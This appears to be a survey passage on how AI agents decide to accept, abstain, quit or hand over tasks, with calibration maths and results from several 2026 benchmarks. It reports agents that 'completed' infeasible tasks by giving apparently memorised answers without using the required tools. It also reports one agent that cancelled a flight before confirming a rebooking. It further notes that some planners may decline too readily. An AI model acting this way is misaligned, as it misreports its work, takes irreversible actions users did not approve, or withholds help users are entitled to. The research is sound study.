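Operators who can't quantify how bad a failure would be can instead set a limit on selective risk and accept as many tasks as possible within it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model.

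### How good must the ranking be?

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks and the operator wants 95%. The odds of success must rise from 60:40, or 1.5, to 95:5, or 19. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, shows that accepting only work that passes a check multiplies the odds by

(share of successes accepted) / (share of failures accepted)

The agent must therefore accept successes about 12.7 times as often as failures.

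To see what this requires of the AUROC, assume that the scores of successes and failures follow two normal distributions (bell curves) with equal variance, whose means are d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. An AUROC of 0.90 gives d = 1.81. A threshold 1.73 standard deviations above the average failure accepts 53.4% of successes and 4.2% of failures, which is the required ratio. Coverage is 0.6 × 0.534 + 0.4 × 0.042 = 0.34, or about a third of all tasks.

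With an AUROC of 0.65, the means are only 0.54 standard deviations apart. The threshold has to be so high that the agent accepts about one task in 100,000. The table gives the coverage at two target success rates:

| AUROC | Coverage at 80% success | Coverage at 95% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0.70 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 54% | 8% |
| 0.90 | 69% | 34% |
| 0.95 | 73% | 50% |
| 1.00 | 75% | 63% |

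Most of the estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected on hard coding tasks had an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.65. Agents with estimates like those could become modestly more reliable by declining tasks, but they wouldn't become dependable. The smallest figures in the table shouldn't be taken literally, because they depend on the extreme tails of the distributions. A real agent may recognise a small group of very easy tasks that a normal curve doesn't describe.

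A better confidence ranking can let a model answer many more questions within the same error limit. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared two confidence scores for Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions, one taken from the probability of its answer and one from asking it whether the answer was correct. The second score raised the AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886, and the share of questions the model could answer with at most 10% errors from 0.9% to 46.3%.

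Recalibration can't produce this kind of gain because it leaves the ranking of tasks unchanged. At any given level of coverage, the agent attempts the same tasks as before and fails the same ones. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) split the gap between a real curve and the perfect one into several sources of error, including poor ranking, and found that standard recalibration does little to close it.

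Confidence estimates can have a low calibration error and still be useless for ranking runs. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) tested confidence estimates for agents built on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. One method, which used a second model's token probabilities, looked well calibrated but ranked runs little better than chance. Recalibration does help an operator find the stopping point on the curve under Chow's rule.

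### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

An operator can choose a threshold by testing several on a calibration set of past runs with known outcomes. A low failure rate on a small set may be luck, so Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, look for a threshold that keeps an upper confidence bound on the failure rate, not just the observed rate, below the target.

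Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a version for question answering that would work the same way for finished runs:

1. Choose the highest acceptable failure rate, α, and the acceptable chance that the guarantee is wrong, δ.
2. List K candidate thresholds before looking at the outcomes.
3. For each threshold, count the accepted runs and the failures among them.
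4. Compute an upper bound on the true failure rate that is wrong with probability at most δ/K.
5. Pick the threshold that accepts the most runs while its bound is no higher than α.

Dividing δ by K corrects for the extra chances that a long list gives a bad threshold to look good. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the target is unattainable.

The guarantee takes many labelled runs. If α and δ are both 5% and there is only one candidate threshold, the exact binomial bound requires 59 accepted runs with no failures, because an agent that fails 5% of the time would have just under a 5% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of succeeding on all 59. With 20 candidates, the number rises to 117. Hoeffding's bound, a simpler formula, requires about 600 runs without failure even for one candidate. These figures count only accepted runs, so an agent that accepts a third of its tasks would need about three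 times as many labelled runs.

These procedures are closely related to conformal prediction, which uses a calibration set to turn almost any score into a statistical guarantee. In its original form, conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Conformal risk control extends the method to limit an average loss. *CORA* (2026) applies it to agents that operate phones, limiting the rate of harmful actions among those the agent executes.

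Limiting errors in single actions doesn't directly limit failed runs, because one bad step can ruin the rest of the run. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) therefore calibrates a robot's threshold on complete attempts at a task.

### What the guarantee leaves out

With α and δ at 5%, the operator can be 95% confident that at most 5% of accepted tasks will fail on average. The guarantee doesn't cover any particular task or type of task. An agent could fail on 1% of refunds and 20% of rebookings and still meet the limit if rebookings were rare.

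Setting a threshold from calibration tasks also assumes that future tasks come from the same source. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on multiple-choice questions. When the mix of question groups changed moderately, a standard threshold exceeded its limit in up to 47% of trials. Using a separate threshold for each group eliminated the observed violations for two of the three models on one benchmark, but reduced the share of questions answered by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, one of those two models declined every question, and the other still exceeded the limit for some groups.

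Agents can face much larger changes in their tasks. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) generated new, harder tasks in the three customer-service domains of tau2-bench. In most of the settings tested, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 82% to 94% of the original tasks but only 28% to 61% of the new ones.

Suppose an operator calibrated a threshold when the agent succeeded on 90% of all tasks and 97% of the tasks it accepted. Applying the threshold multiplies the odds of success by about 3.6. If the overall success rate falls to 50% and the score separates successes from failures as well as before, the same threshold yields a 78% success rate among accepted tasks, and their failure rate rises from 3% to 22%.

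A new model or new agent software can break the guarantee in the same way, as the overconfident predictions for GPT-5 mini in Cao's test suggest. The operator can catch such a change by checking a random sample of accepted runs, but has to collect new labelled runs to restore the guarantee.

### Results for agents

*Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, October 2026) scored tau2-bench runs with a small open-weight model that reads the same context as the agent. The scores separated successful runs from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.68. Accepting only the top-scoring half of the runs raised the success rate from 77.2% to 86.7%, whereas a perfect ranking would have raised it to 100%. The calculation with normal distributions predicts 86%, so it seems fairly accurate at moderate coverage.

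*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with XConf, a method that uses the agent's track record. After each run, XConf finds the 50 most similar past runs in which the model had stated a similar confidence, and calculates the fraction that succeeded. It also shows the model the record, asks for a revised estimate, and averages that estimate with the fraction.

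Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded on 80.5% of tasks in AppWorld, the benchmark of email, payment and shopping apps. Withholding the 10% of runs with the lowest confidence raised the success rate among the remaining runs to 89.2%. The rate would have been 89.4% (80.5/90) if every withheld run had been a failure, so almost all of them were. This was the largest gain on the agent tasks, and it required a collection of graded runs on similar work.

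*MuninAI* (2026) reports how well the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b answered questions about scientific papers. With an agent framework around it, the model answered 63% of questions and got 10% of those wrong. On its own, it answered 84% and got 52% wrong. The framework probably also helped the model find answers, so declining questions explains only part of the improvement.

### Declining the task or withholding the result

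An operator can set a threshold for the estimated chance of success and apply it before the agent starts or after it finishes. Declining in advance saves the cost of the run and prevents side effects, but the estimate has to rely on little more than the request. If the operator decides after the run whether to withhold the result, the estimate can draw on a closer inspection, but the operator has already paid for the work.

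In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) at Google tested screening both before and after an agent tried to fix real bugs. The agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted each of 174 bugs 20 times. Beforehand, a cheaper model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read only the bug report and predicted whether the agent would succeed. The system declined bugs with a predicted chance of success below 50%. Afterwards, the system ran tests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a description of what a correct fix should do and judged each patch against it.

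The table shows the effect of adding stricter filters. The last column multiplies the first two, to show how many working fixes a developer would expect after reading one patch per bug:

| Filter | Bugs left | Success rate | Expected fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | 20 |
| Decline bugs in advance | 39 | 21% | 8 |
| Also require the reviewer's approval | 33 | 29% | 10 |
| Also require a score in the top quarter | 25 | 35% | 9 |
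| Also require a score in the top tenth | 12 | 53% | 6 |

Without filters, a developer would read about nine patches for every working fix. With the strictest filters, they would read about two, but the system would offer patches for only 7% of the bugs. The expected number of fixes rises slightly in the third row because the reviewer can discard bad patches and keep good ones for the same bug. This advantage depends on making 20 attempts.

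Declining bugs in advance also lost many possible fixes. The agent had solved 47 of the bugs at least once in its 20 attempts, but the advance filter kept only about 17 of them.

The two filters worked better together than either did alone. This is a little surprising, because the reviewer saw the bug report as well as the patch and so had more information than the advance filter. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that seeing a finished patch may make the reviewer more likely to judge the attempt successful, while the advance filter's decision depends on the quality of the report. Kaddour and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why their agents ranked runs slightly better before the work than after it.

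A patch is easy to withhold because it changes nothing until someone merges it. Many other results take effect before the run ends. In an illustrative case from *Confidence Comes from Experience*, an agent orders groceries but leaves out the delivery slot, so the date defaults to today. A low score afterwards warns the owner but doesn't cancel the order. The 89.2% success rate in AppWorld therefore describes only the runs the operator would rely on. The withheld runs may have left wrong payments or messages behind.

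One alternative is to check each action before it happens. Zhao and colleagues' small model scores a tool call in about 0.15 seconds. Accepting only the top-scoring half of calls raised the accuracy of the accepted calls by 5 percentage points on one benchmark and 16 on another. But such tests usually score recorded actions, and blocking an action in a live run would change what follows. *Critic Experience Bank* (2026), which simulates the review of a web agent's least certain steps, states that it doesn't model those later changes.

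### Dependable work or valuable work?

The case for a narrow agent is that unreliable results burden the people who receive them. Cambronero and colleagues argue that bad patches waste developers' time and erode their trust in automated changes. If developers stop reading the patches, they miss the good ones too. An agent that is right 95% of the time on a limited set of tasks may also need much less checking, so it could save more work than a broader agent whose every result needs a full review.

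The tasks an agent declines may be the ones where help is worth most. Google's filter favoured bugs with a clear problem, a known location and a simple fix, which a developer could probably have fixed quickly anyway. But the accepted bugs also had more detailed reports, which averaged 1,239 characters, against 772 for declined bugs, and mentioned more names from the code. Some declined bugs may therefore have been easy but poorly described, and asking for more detail might have got them accepted. Cambronero and colleagues did not measure the value of the fixes, so their results can't show whether the declined bugs were the ones most worth fixing.

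Chow's rule can take value into account. If a success is worth V, the agent should accept when

p > (F − D) / (F + V)

With F = 10 and D = 1, the threshold is 90% for a task with no added value and 30% for a task worth 20. A fixed limit on the failure rate does not account for this difference and can make an agent decline a task well worth attempting.

The damage from failure often grows with the value of the task. A large bank transfer is worth more than a small one, but sending it to the wrong account also loses more money. If V, F and D all grow by the same factor, the threshold doesn't change. The objection is therefore strongest for tasks where success is valuable and failure does little damage, such as looking for a proof that a computer can check. It is much weaker for irreversible actions.

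Making the agent better at its tasks reduces the conflict. In question-answering experiments, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that models trained to abstain outperformed a good external threshold mainly because they gave better answers, not because they made better choices about when to abstain. By the calculation used for the coverage table, with an AUROC of 0.80 and a target of 95% success, raising an agent's overall success rate from 60% to 80% would increase coverage from 8% to 38%, even if the agent became no better at ranking its tasks.

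## When should an agent continue, quit or ask for help, in theory?

In theory, an agent should choose whichever option has the highest expected value from now on, regardless of the resources it has already used. That value depends on the chance of success, the resources needed to finish or get help, how useful the help would be, and what the agent could still learn by continuing. Most of the mathematics is decades old. Several papers applied it to language models in 2026, and some found that predicting failure accurately is not enough, because help can rescue some failing runs but not others.

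### A task worth 20

Suppose an agent gains 20 points if it succeeds and none if it fails, and finishing the task takes away another 5 points either way. If the chance of success is p, finishing is worth 20p − 5 points on average and quitting is worth 0, so the agent should quit when p is below 25%.

The formula leaves out what the agent has already spent, because continuing can't recover it. Past spending matters only as evidence about p. An agent that has searched for a bug for an hour without finding it should probably lower its estimate of p. A nearly finished run can be worth completing even when its chance of success is poor, because little of the cost remains. If only 1 of the 5 is left, any chance above 5% justifies continuing.

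Now suppose the agent can ask for help, which reduces its payoff by 4 but raises its chance of success to 90%. The expected payoff of asking is 0.9 × 20 − 5 − 4 = 9. This is always better than quitting, and it is better than continuing alone when 20p − 5 is less than 9, or p is below 70%. If help reduces the payoff by 14 instead, the expected payoff of asking is −1, so the agent should never ask. It should then quit when p is below 25%, as before. Chow's threshold for accepting or declining a task is the one-time version of this comparison.

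### Paying to find out

An agent with a 20% chance of success should apparently quit, since finishing is worth 20 × 0.2 − 5 = −1. But suppose that a test costing 2 would reveal whether the task is doomed, and that the agent is sure to succeed if it isn't. If the agent pays for the test and then finishes regardless of the result, it spends 7 to gain 4 on average, a loss of 3. If it quits whenever the test shows that the task is doomed, it pays the remaining 5 only one time in five, and the plan is worth

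0.2 × (20 − 5) − 2 = +1

An agent that looks only one step ahead would miss this plan. The next step costs 2 and earns nothing by itself, so the agent would quit too early. The benefit comes from the better decision it can make afterwards. The table shows when the test is worth buying:

| Chance of success | Finish without testing | Test, then finish only if possible | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
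| 10% | −3 | −0.5 | Quit |
| 20% | −1 | +1 | Test |
| 50% | +5 | +5.5 | Test |
| 80% | +11 | +10 | Finish |

The value of information is the expected value of the best plan with the information, minus the expected value of the best plan without it. At a 20% chance of success, the test would be worth 3, so the agent should pay up to 3 for it. At 80%, it would be worth only 1, because the agent would usually finish anyway. A test that misses half of the doomed tasks would be worth only 1 at 20%, which is less than its price of 2.

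Choosing when to stop as evidence arrives is an optimal stopping problem. The solution works backwards from the last decision. At each point,

value now = the largest of: value of quitting, value of asking, and expected value after the next step − cost of the next step

The last term includes every later chance to quit or ask. A rule that leaves out those later chances is called myopic.

Waiting to ask for help can also be dangerous. Lin and colleagues note that an irreversible action can rule out good outcomes that were still possible with help, so help is usually most useful before the agent takes such an action. An agent that is unsure whether to send an email should ask before sending it, even if the recipient's reply would make the answer obvious.

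Asking the user is another way to get information. In 1999, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz analysed when software should act on a guess about what its user wants, when it should ask and when it should do nothing. His method assumes that the software has a probability that the user wants the action and a value for each outcome. The software then picks the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose a wanted action is worth 10, an unwanted one is worth −10, and asking a question subtracts 2 because it interrupts the user. If p is now the chance that the user wants the action, acting is worth 20p − 10 and asking is worth 10p − 2. The software should do nothing when p is below 20%, ask between 20% and 80%, and act above 80%.

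One method that Lin and colleagues describe picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty about the user's intent the most, and asks it only if the expected gain outweighs the burden of interrupting the user. But the question that reduces uncertainty the most isn't always the most useful. An agent might have no idea which of ten file formats the user prefers, but it can convert the file later. It is much more important to resolve a 5% doubt about whether the user wants the originals deleted, even though that involves much less uncertainty.

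### Older models of when to stop

Abraham Wald's sequential test, published in 1945, covers the case where only evidence is missing. Suppose every run is either good or bad, and a routine check passes 80% of the time in a good run and 40% of the time in a bad one. Each pass then doubles the odds that the run is good, and each failure divides them by three. Wald's rule, as Lin and colleagues set it out, multiplies these ratios together and keeps checking while the product stays between

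β / (1 − α) and (1 − β) / α

where α is the tolerated rate of accepting bad runs and β is the tolerated rate of rejecting good ones. With both at 5%, the limits are 1/19 and 19. Five passes in a row bring the product to 32, and the agent can accept the run. Three failures in a row bring it to 1/27, and the agent should quit. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer checks on average.

Wald's test assumes that the pass rates are known and that the checks are independent for a given type of run. But in an agent's run, one misread file can cause several failures in a row, and the test would count the same mistake several times. An ordinary statistical test can't simply be repeated after every step, because its error rate holds only if it is run once. Statisticians have tests that allow continuous monitoring, but Lin and colleagues say that adapting them to agents' runs is still an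 open problem.

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, considered a choice between several untried options, often pictured as closed boxes. Each box has its own opening cost c and an uncertain prize X, independent of the others. The searcher knows the distributions and keeps only the best prize. The key number is the reservation value z, which solves

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

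A box's reservation value is the amount z such that a searcher already holding a prize worth z would gain just enough from opening the box, on average, to cover its cost. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) restates the optimal rule, which is to open boxes from the highest reservation value to the lowest and stop once a prize is worth more than the reservation value of every unopened box.

Suppose an agent has two ways to speed up a program. Tuning it takes effort worth 2 and yields an improvement worth 10 or 5, with equal chances. Rewriting it takes effort worth 3 and yields an improvement worth 30 with a 20% chance and nothing otherwise. The agent should try the rewrite first because its reservation value is 15 and tuning's is 6, even though tuning takes less effort and yields a larger improvement on average (7.5 against 6). If the rewrite works, the agent can skip the tuning, whereas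 the rewrite would be worth trying even after the best tuning result. After subtracting effort, starting with the rewrite is worth 7.4 on average, compared with 7.0 for starting with the tuning. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) discusses a similar case from Weitzman's paper.

By the same rule, an agent should quit the task worth 20 when p is below 25%, because the task's reservation value, 20 − 5/p, is then negative. Weitzman's assumption of independence is doubtful for agents, because two approaches to the same bug often fail for the same reason. If the first approach fails, the agent should then lower its estimate of the chance that the second will work.

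In both of these models, unfinished work is worth nothing. An anytime algorithm, such as a route planner that keeps improving its route, can deliver something useful whenever it stops. The optimal rule is to stop when the current result is worth at least as much as the expected value of continuing, which the algorithm estimates from how quickly results improved on past problems. If a draft report is worth $12 now, and another hour of work costs $2 and has a 25% chance of raising the report's worth to $18, the expected gain of $1.50 is less than the cost, so the agent should deliver the draft.

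Hansen and Zilberstein (1996) extended this approach to cases where judging the current result uses resources and is error-prone, so the agent has to plan when to check as well as when to stop. Their later paper, *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (2001), solves such problems by dynamic programming, the backward calculation described above. Hansen and Cohen (1992), in *Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines*, had used the same method for tasks that have value only if they finish on time. They found that a program with no model of how long tasks take can learn the rule from experience. These methods suit research reports better than code patches, because a half-finished patch usually fails its tests.

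Restarting is another alternative to quitting. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman analysed it in 1993 for programs that always find a correct answer eventually but take a random amount of time. If T is the running time and the program restarts whenever it reaches a cutoff τ, the expected total time is

E[min(T, τ)] / P(T ≤ τ)

If a program restarts whenever it reaches a time cutoff, the average total time it needs is the average length of an attempt divided by the chance that an attempt succeeds. The division accounts for repeated attempts. A program that takes 10 minutes half the time and 1,000 minutes otherwise needs 505 minutes on average without restarts. With a 10-minute cutoff, it needs 20 minutes on average.

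If the distribution of running times is unknown, a preset schedule of cutoffs still works fairly well. The schedule begins 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, so most attempts are short and a few are long. Vieira gives a guarantee that its expected time exceeds that of the best fixed cutoff by at most a logarithmic factor.

This theory covers giving up on an attempt but not on the task, because it assumes that success is always possible and easy to recognise. Suppose instead that half of all tasks are impossible, and that each attempt at a possible one has a 50% chance of success. The first attempt then has a 25% chance of success. That chance falls to 17% after one failure and 10% after two. If success gains the agent 20 points and each attempt loses it 3, an attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 15%, so the agent should quit after two failures. The agent needs to consider only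 the next attempt, because an attempt that isn't worth making now can't become worth making after another failure.

### Quitting partway through an answer

A language model can also stop while it is still working out an answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) assigns a reward of 1 to a correct answer, 0 to a wrong answer and r to abstaining, where r is the value of a fallback such as asking a person. After every token, the model abstains if its chance of eventually being right is below r.

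Davidov and colleagues prove that, with exact probabilities, this rule is never worse than always answering or than deciding from the question alone. It can still be worse than waiting. Suppose the chance of success is 40%, r is 0.5 and the next step will move the chance to either 80% or 0%, with equal probability. The rule has the model abstain at once and earn 0.5. Waiting one step and then choosing would earn an average of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. Davidov and colleagues include a term for this loss when they compare the rule with rules that decide at a fixed point, and they link it to the "option value of waiting".

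The reward also doesn't count the computation used to generate text, so a model with exact probabilities could never do worse by finishing its answer before deciding. The practical reason to stop early is therefore to save computation, which the formula represents only indirectly through the choice of r.

Davidov and colleagues trained a small probe to estimate the chance of success, labelling every token by whether the final answer was correct. On competition mathematics, Phi-3-mini answered 16% of problems correctly without abstaining. When it abstained on 90% of problems, it answered 64% of the rest correctly, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point whether to abstain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 43% correctly without abstaining and 91% at the same abstention rate, compared with 75% for the best fixed-point method.

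These results depend only on how well the probe ranks answers, because the researchers set the threshold so that the model abstained at a chosen rate. An operator who sets r directly from the value of the fallback also needs calibrated probabilities. Davidov and colleagues suggest letting r vary during the answer, since a nearly solved problem may be worth finishing even at moderate confidence. The tests covered single answers, mostly in mathematics, so they don't show how well the rule works for agents that use tools.

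### Handing over to a stronger model

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats this decision as an optimal stopping problem. A cheap junior model works on a task for up to T steps, at a cost of κ per step, and updates its estimated chance of success from signals such as token probabilities. At any step it can hand the task to a senior model, which costs γ and succeeds with probability q. A wrong final answer carries a penalty of L.

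The one-step rule compares handing over now with finishing alone. The expected cost is γ + (1 − q)L for handing over and (T − t)κ + (1 − b)L for finishing, where b is the junior's chance of success at step t. The junior should hand over when b is below

q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

In a simulation, Shaikh set T = 40, q = 0.9, L = 1, the cost of a step at κ = 0.002 and the cost of a handover at γ = 0.15. With these values, the one-step rule's threshold is 82.8% at the first step and 75% at the last. Because the junior succeeds only 60% of the time, the rule handed over 62% of tasks after a single signal. The full calculation gives much lower thresholds, between 2% and 8%, until the last step. Another step costs a seventy-fifth as much as a handover and brings new evidence, so waiting is usually worthwhile.

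| Policy | Tasks handed over | Correct answers | Computing cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior only | 0% | 60.1% | 0.080 |
| Senior only | 100% | 90.1% | 0.150 |
| One-step rule | 68% | 93.4% | 0.129 |
| Optimal stopping | 40% | 96.0% | 0.111 |

The last two rows beat the senior model only because the simulation gives the senior model a 90% chance of success on every task, however hard. Shaikh warns against drawing conclusions from that margin.

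Shaikh proves that the best policy has a threshold at each step, provided the signals are independent for tasks with the same outcome. The threshold can rise or fall during a run. Handing over early avoids the cost of the remaining steps, while waiting provides new evidence. When Shaikh raised the cost per step to 0.02, the threshold was close to 100% for the first 20 steps, fell to about 20% near step 37 and then rose again.

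All of this assumes that the junior's estimates are right. At the one-step threshold, acting on wrong estimates adds a loss of at most L times their average error. The worst cases are tasks where the junior is confident but wrong. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing tasks look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the junior asked for help less often. Because a low calibration error doesn't rule out such losses, Shaikh recommends training the estimates to minimise the Brier score.

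Shaikh also tested the idea on 257 short Python tasks, using Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5 billion parameters as the junior and 7 billion as the senior. The junior solved 62% of the tasks alone and the senior 81%. With a fixed threshold of 50%, the junior handed over 37% of tasks and the pair solved 75%. The pair generated about as many tokens as the junior did alone, but each of the senior's tokens takes more computation. Shaikh did not test the optimal stopping schedule in this experiment, so its advantage on real models is still unknown. Acting early also meant relying on weak evidence, because the AUROC of the junior's estimate was 0.51 at the start of an answer, compared with 0.76 at the end.

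The test also contradicts the assumption that q is constant, because help was less reliable on the tasks where the junior needed it. The senior solved about 96% of the tasks that the junior could solve, but only 56% of those that the junior failed.

### Would stepping in change the outcome?

If help is more useful in some runs than in others, an agent needs to know more than its risk of failure to decide whether to ask for it. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs with the same 82% risk of failure. A stronger agent could rescue the first, but nobody could rescue the second. The agent should therefore hand over the first run and quit the second, but any threshold based only on risk would treat them the same way.

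They propose estimating the intervention advantage instead:

advantage of action i = expected value if i happens now − expected value if the agent continues

If an agent can only continue or intervene, it should intervene when that has the higher expected value, after accounting for the drawbacks of both options. If it can also quit, it should compare the expected values of all three.

Ordinary records can't provide these values, because they contain the result of only one choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore replayed runs from ALFWorld, the simulated household, up to a chosen point and tried every option from there: letting the small agent continue, handing over to an expert program, or quitting. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%.

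The researchers then trained two predictors with the same inputs and method, one to predict failure and the other to predict the value of handing over. Regret, the average value lost compared with the best choice in each case, was 0.51 for the failure predictor and 0.09 for the predictor of the handover's value. Recalibrating the agent's confidence, which can't change how the runs are ranked, cut the calibration error from 0.46 to 0.01 but didn't improve the decisions.

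The advantage held up when GPT-5.4 replaced the expert program on 300 new tasks. A controller trained on the results of all three options handed over 35% of runs, and 45% of tasks succeeded. A controller based on failure risk handed over 48%, and 37% succeeded. But with success scored as 1 and failure as -1, the better controller averaged only 0.03 more per task than quitting every task at the start. The gains were also much smaller on mathematics and factual questions, where the only help was having the same model recheck its answer.

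This is consistent with Shaikh's emphasis on calibration. If help works equally well on every task, its advantage depends only on the agent's own chance of success and the remaining cost, so accurate estimates of that chance are enough. Otherwise, the agent also needs to predict how well help will work on each task.

Intervening can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the change in the success rate as

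p × r − (1 − p) × d

where p is now the share of runs that fail without intervention, r is the share of those that intervention rescues and d is the share of successful runs that it disrupts. Intervention helps only when p is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot on ALFWorld, r was 12% and d was 56%, so intervention would help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. The agent, built on Qwen-3-8B, failed 89% of the time, and in the full test intervention raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. The pilot had only 50 tasks and few successes, so its estimate of d is rough.

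Intervening when an agent is predicted to fail can do harm on easier tasks, even if the predictions are accurate. Vasudev and colleagues used a monitor that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94, and then either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent that it was likely to fail. On HotpotQA questions, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64% without intervention to at most 38.5% with it. The other two models did no better with intervention than without it.

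Some errors need no intervention because the agent corrects them itself. *When to Intervene?* (2026) therefore predicts, when an error occurs, whether the agent will recover. The prediction combines recovery patterns from past runs with a language model's assessment of the current error.

In web research, intervening during a run appears to help less than intervening after it ends. Li and colleagues compared a method that intervenes at uncertain steps with one that intervenes only after the run ends. The second was more accurate for both models tested on all three benchmarks, with a similar number of steps. The agents' confidence was a good guide only at the end of a run. Flagging runs with final confidence below 90% caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed.

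## Do agents give up on hopeless work, and can failing runs be stopped early?

AI agents often keep working on tasks they cannot complete, even after seeing clear evidence of the obstacle. Explicit instructions about when to stop help many models. Runs that could succeed but won't are harder to recognise, though small monitoring programs can stop some of them early. In published tests, these monitors saved between 0 and 60% of the computation, but they usually also stopped some runs that would have succeeded.

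*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) points out that whether a task is feasible depends on the task and its environment, while success also depends on the agent. If an agent has to issue a refund but has no access to the payment system, the task is infeasible for any agent. If it has access but misreads the refund policy, the run will fail, but another attempt might work. An agent with an infeasible task should stop and report what is missing, whereas a run that is going badly may be worth restarting. A missing tool can show conclusively that a task is infeasible, but signs of trouble during a run only indicate that failure is more likely.

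### Tasks with a missing tool

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice that they lack an essential tool. Its method, FeasiGen, makes solvable tasks infeasible by removing the tools that every successful run used. The researchers ran GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks from four public benchmarks to identify these tools, and produced 1,036 altered tasks. Two annotators checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that 94.7% were infeasible. In about half of the remaining cases, another tool could do the same job, such as a search engine in place of a dictionary.

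Nine models then attempted these tasks. The prompt told them to assess first whether the available tools were sufficient and, if not, to reply only with "STOP" and the name of what was missing. It also told them not to fill the gap from their own knowledge or try workarounds. The false continue rate is the share of infeasible tasks on which a model went ahead anyway. The table gives the average over the four benchmarks, and how many tokens a failed attempt used compared with an early stop:

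| Model | False continue rate | Tokens, relative to stopping early |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 4.5 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 2.3 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 2.7 times |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.9% | 2.8 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 2.9 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4% | 2.7 times |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 3.6 times |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61.1% | 3.4 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 5.0 times |

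These agents had instructions to look for this problem, so agents without those instructions would probably continue more often. Rates also varied a lot between benchmarks. On customer-service tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued 99% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 25%.

Cheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which a model "continued" with an infeasible task and apparently completed it. In 91 of them, the model had given an answer without calling any of the required tools, rather than searching at length. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from the public benchmarks. It is unclear how common such answers were, because each model's reported number of completed tasks is identical to the number of all tasks on which it continued.

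Splitting the work between two agents lowered the rate. In this design, a planner breaks the task down and lists the capabilities it needs before an executor makes any tool calls. Cheng and colleagues highlight a fall from 54.6% to 17.5%, which compares DeepSeek-V4-Pro working alone with the same model under a GPT-5.5 planner. Most of that fall could come from letting a better judge decide, since GPT-5.5 continued on only 23.5% of tasks when it worked alone. A fairer comparison keeps the model that makes the judgement the same:

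| Model | Alone | As planner, with various executors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6% to 17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8% to 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 2.6% to 4.1% |

Every model did better as a planner, so separating planning from execution seems to help. But the researchers ran the pairs only on infeasible tasks, where a planner that rejected every task would score perfectly. The very low rates for Qwen3.5-122B may partly reflect a planner that gives up too easily.

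### Giving up on the right tasks

A useful test therefore has to include tasks that the agent should complete. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and decline or ask for clarification on the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing parameter, a contradictory record or a broken tool. An agent that always acts or always declines gets no pair completely right, and one that decides at random gets at most 25% of pairs right.

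The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. The ability to hold back was largely unrelated to the ability to complete tasks. Some agents recognised the problem only after doing damage. For example, when a user asked an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure, it cancelled the flight before finding that no suitable seat was available.

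A small test from November 2026 had better results. In *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, an agent worked on 50 tasks involving an operating system and an image editor, and declared all 14 of the infeasible ones impossible. It also gave up on one feasible task after confirming that two photo-processing programs were not installed, although earlier runs had completed that task another way. With only 14 infeasible tasks and one run per task, the test doesn't show that the problem is solved.

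### Enough evidence to stop

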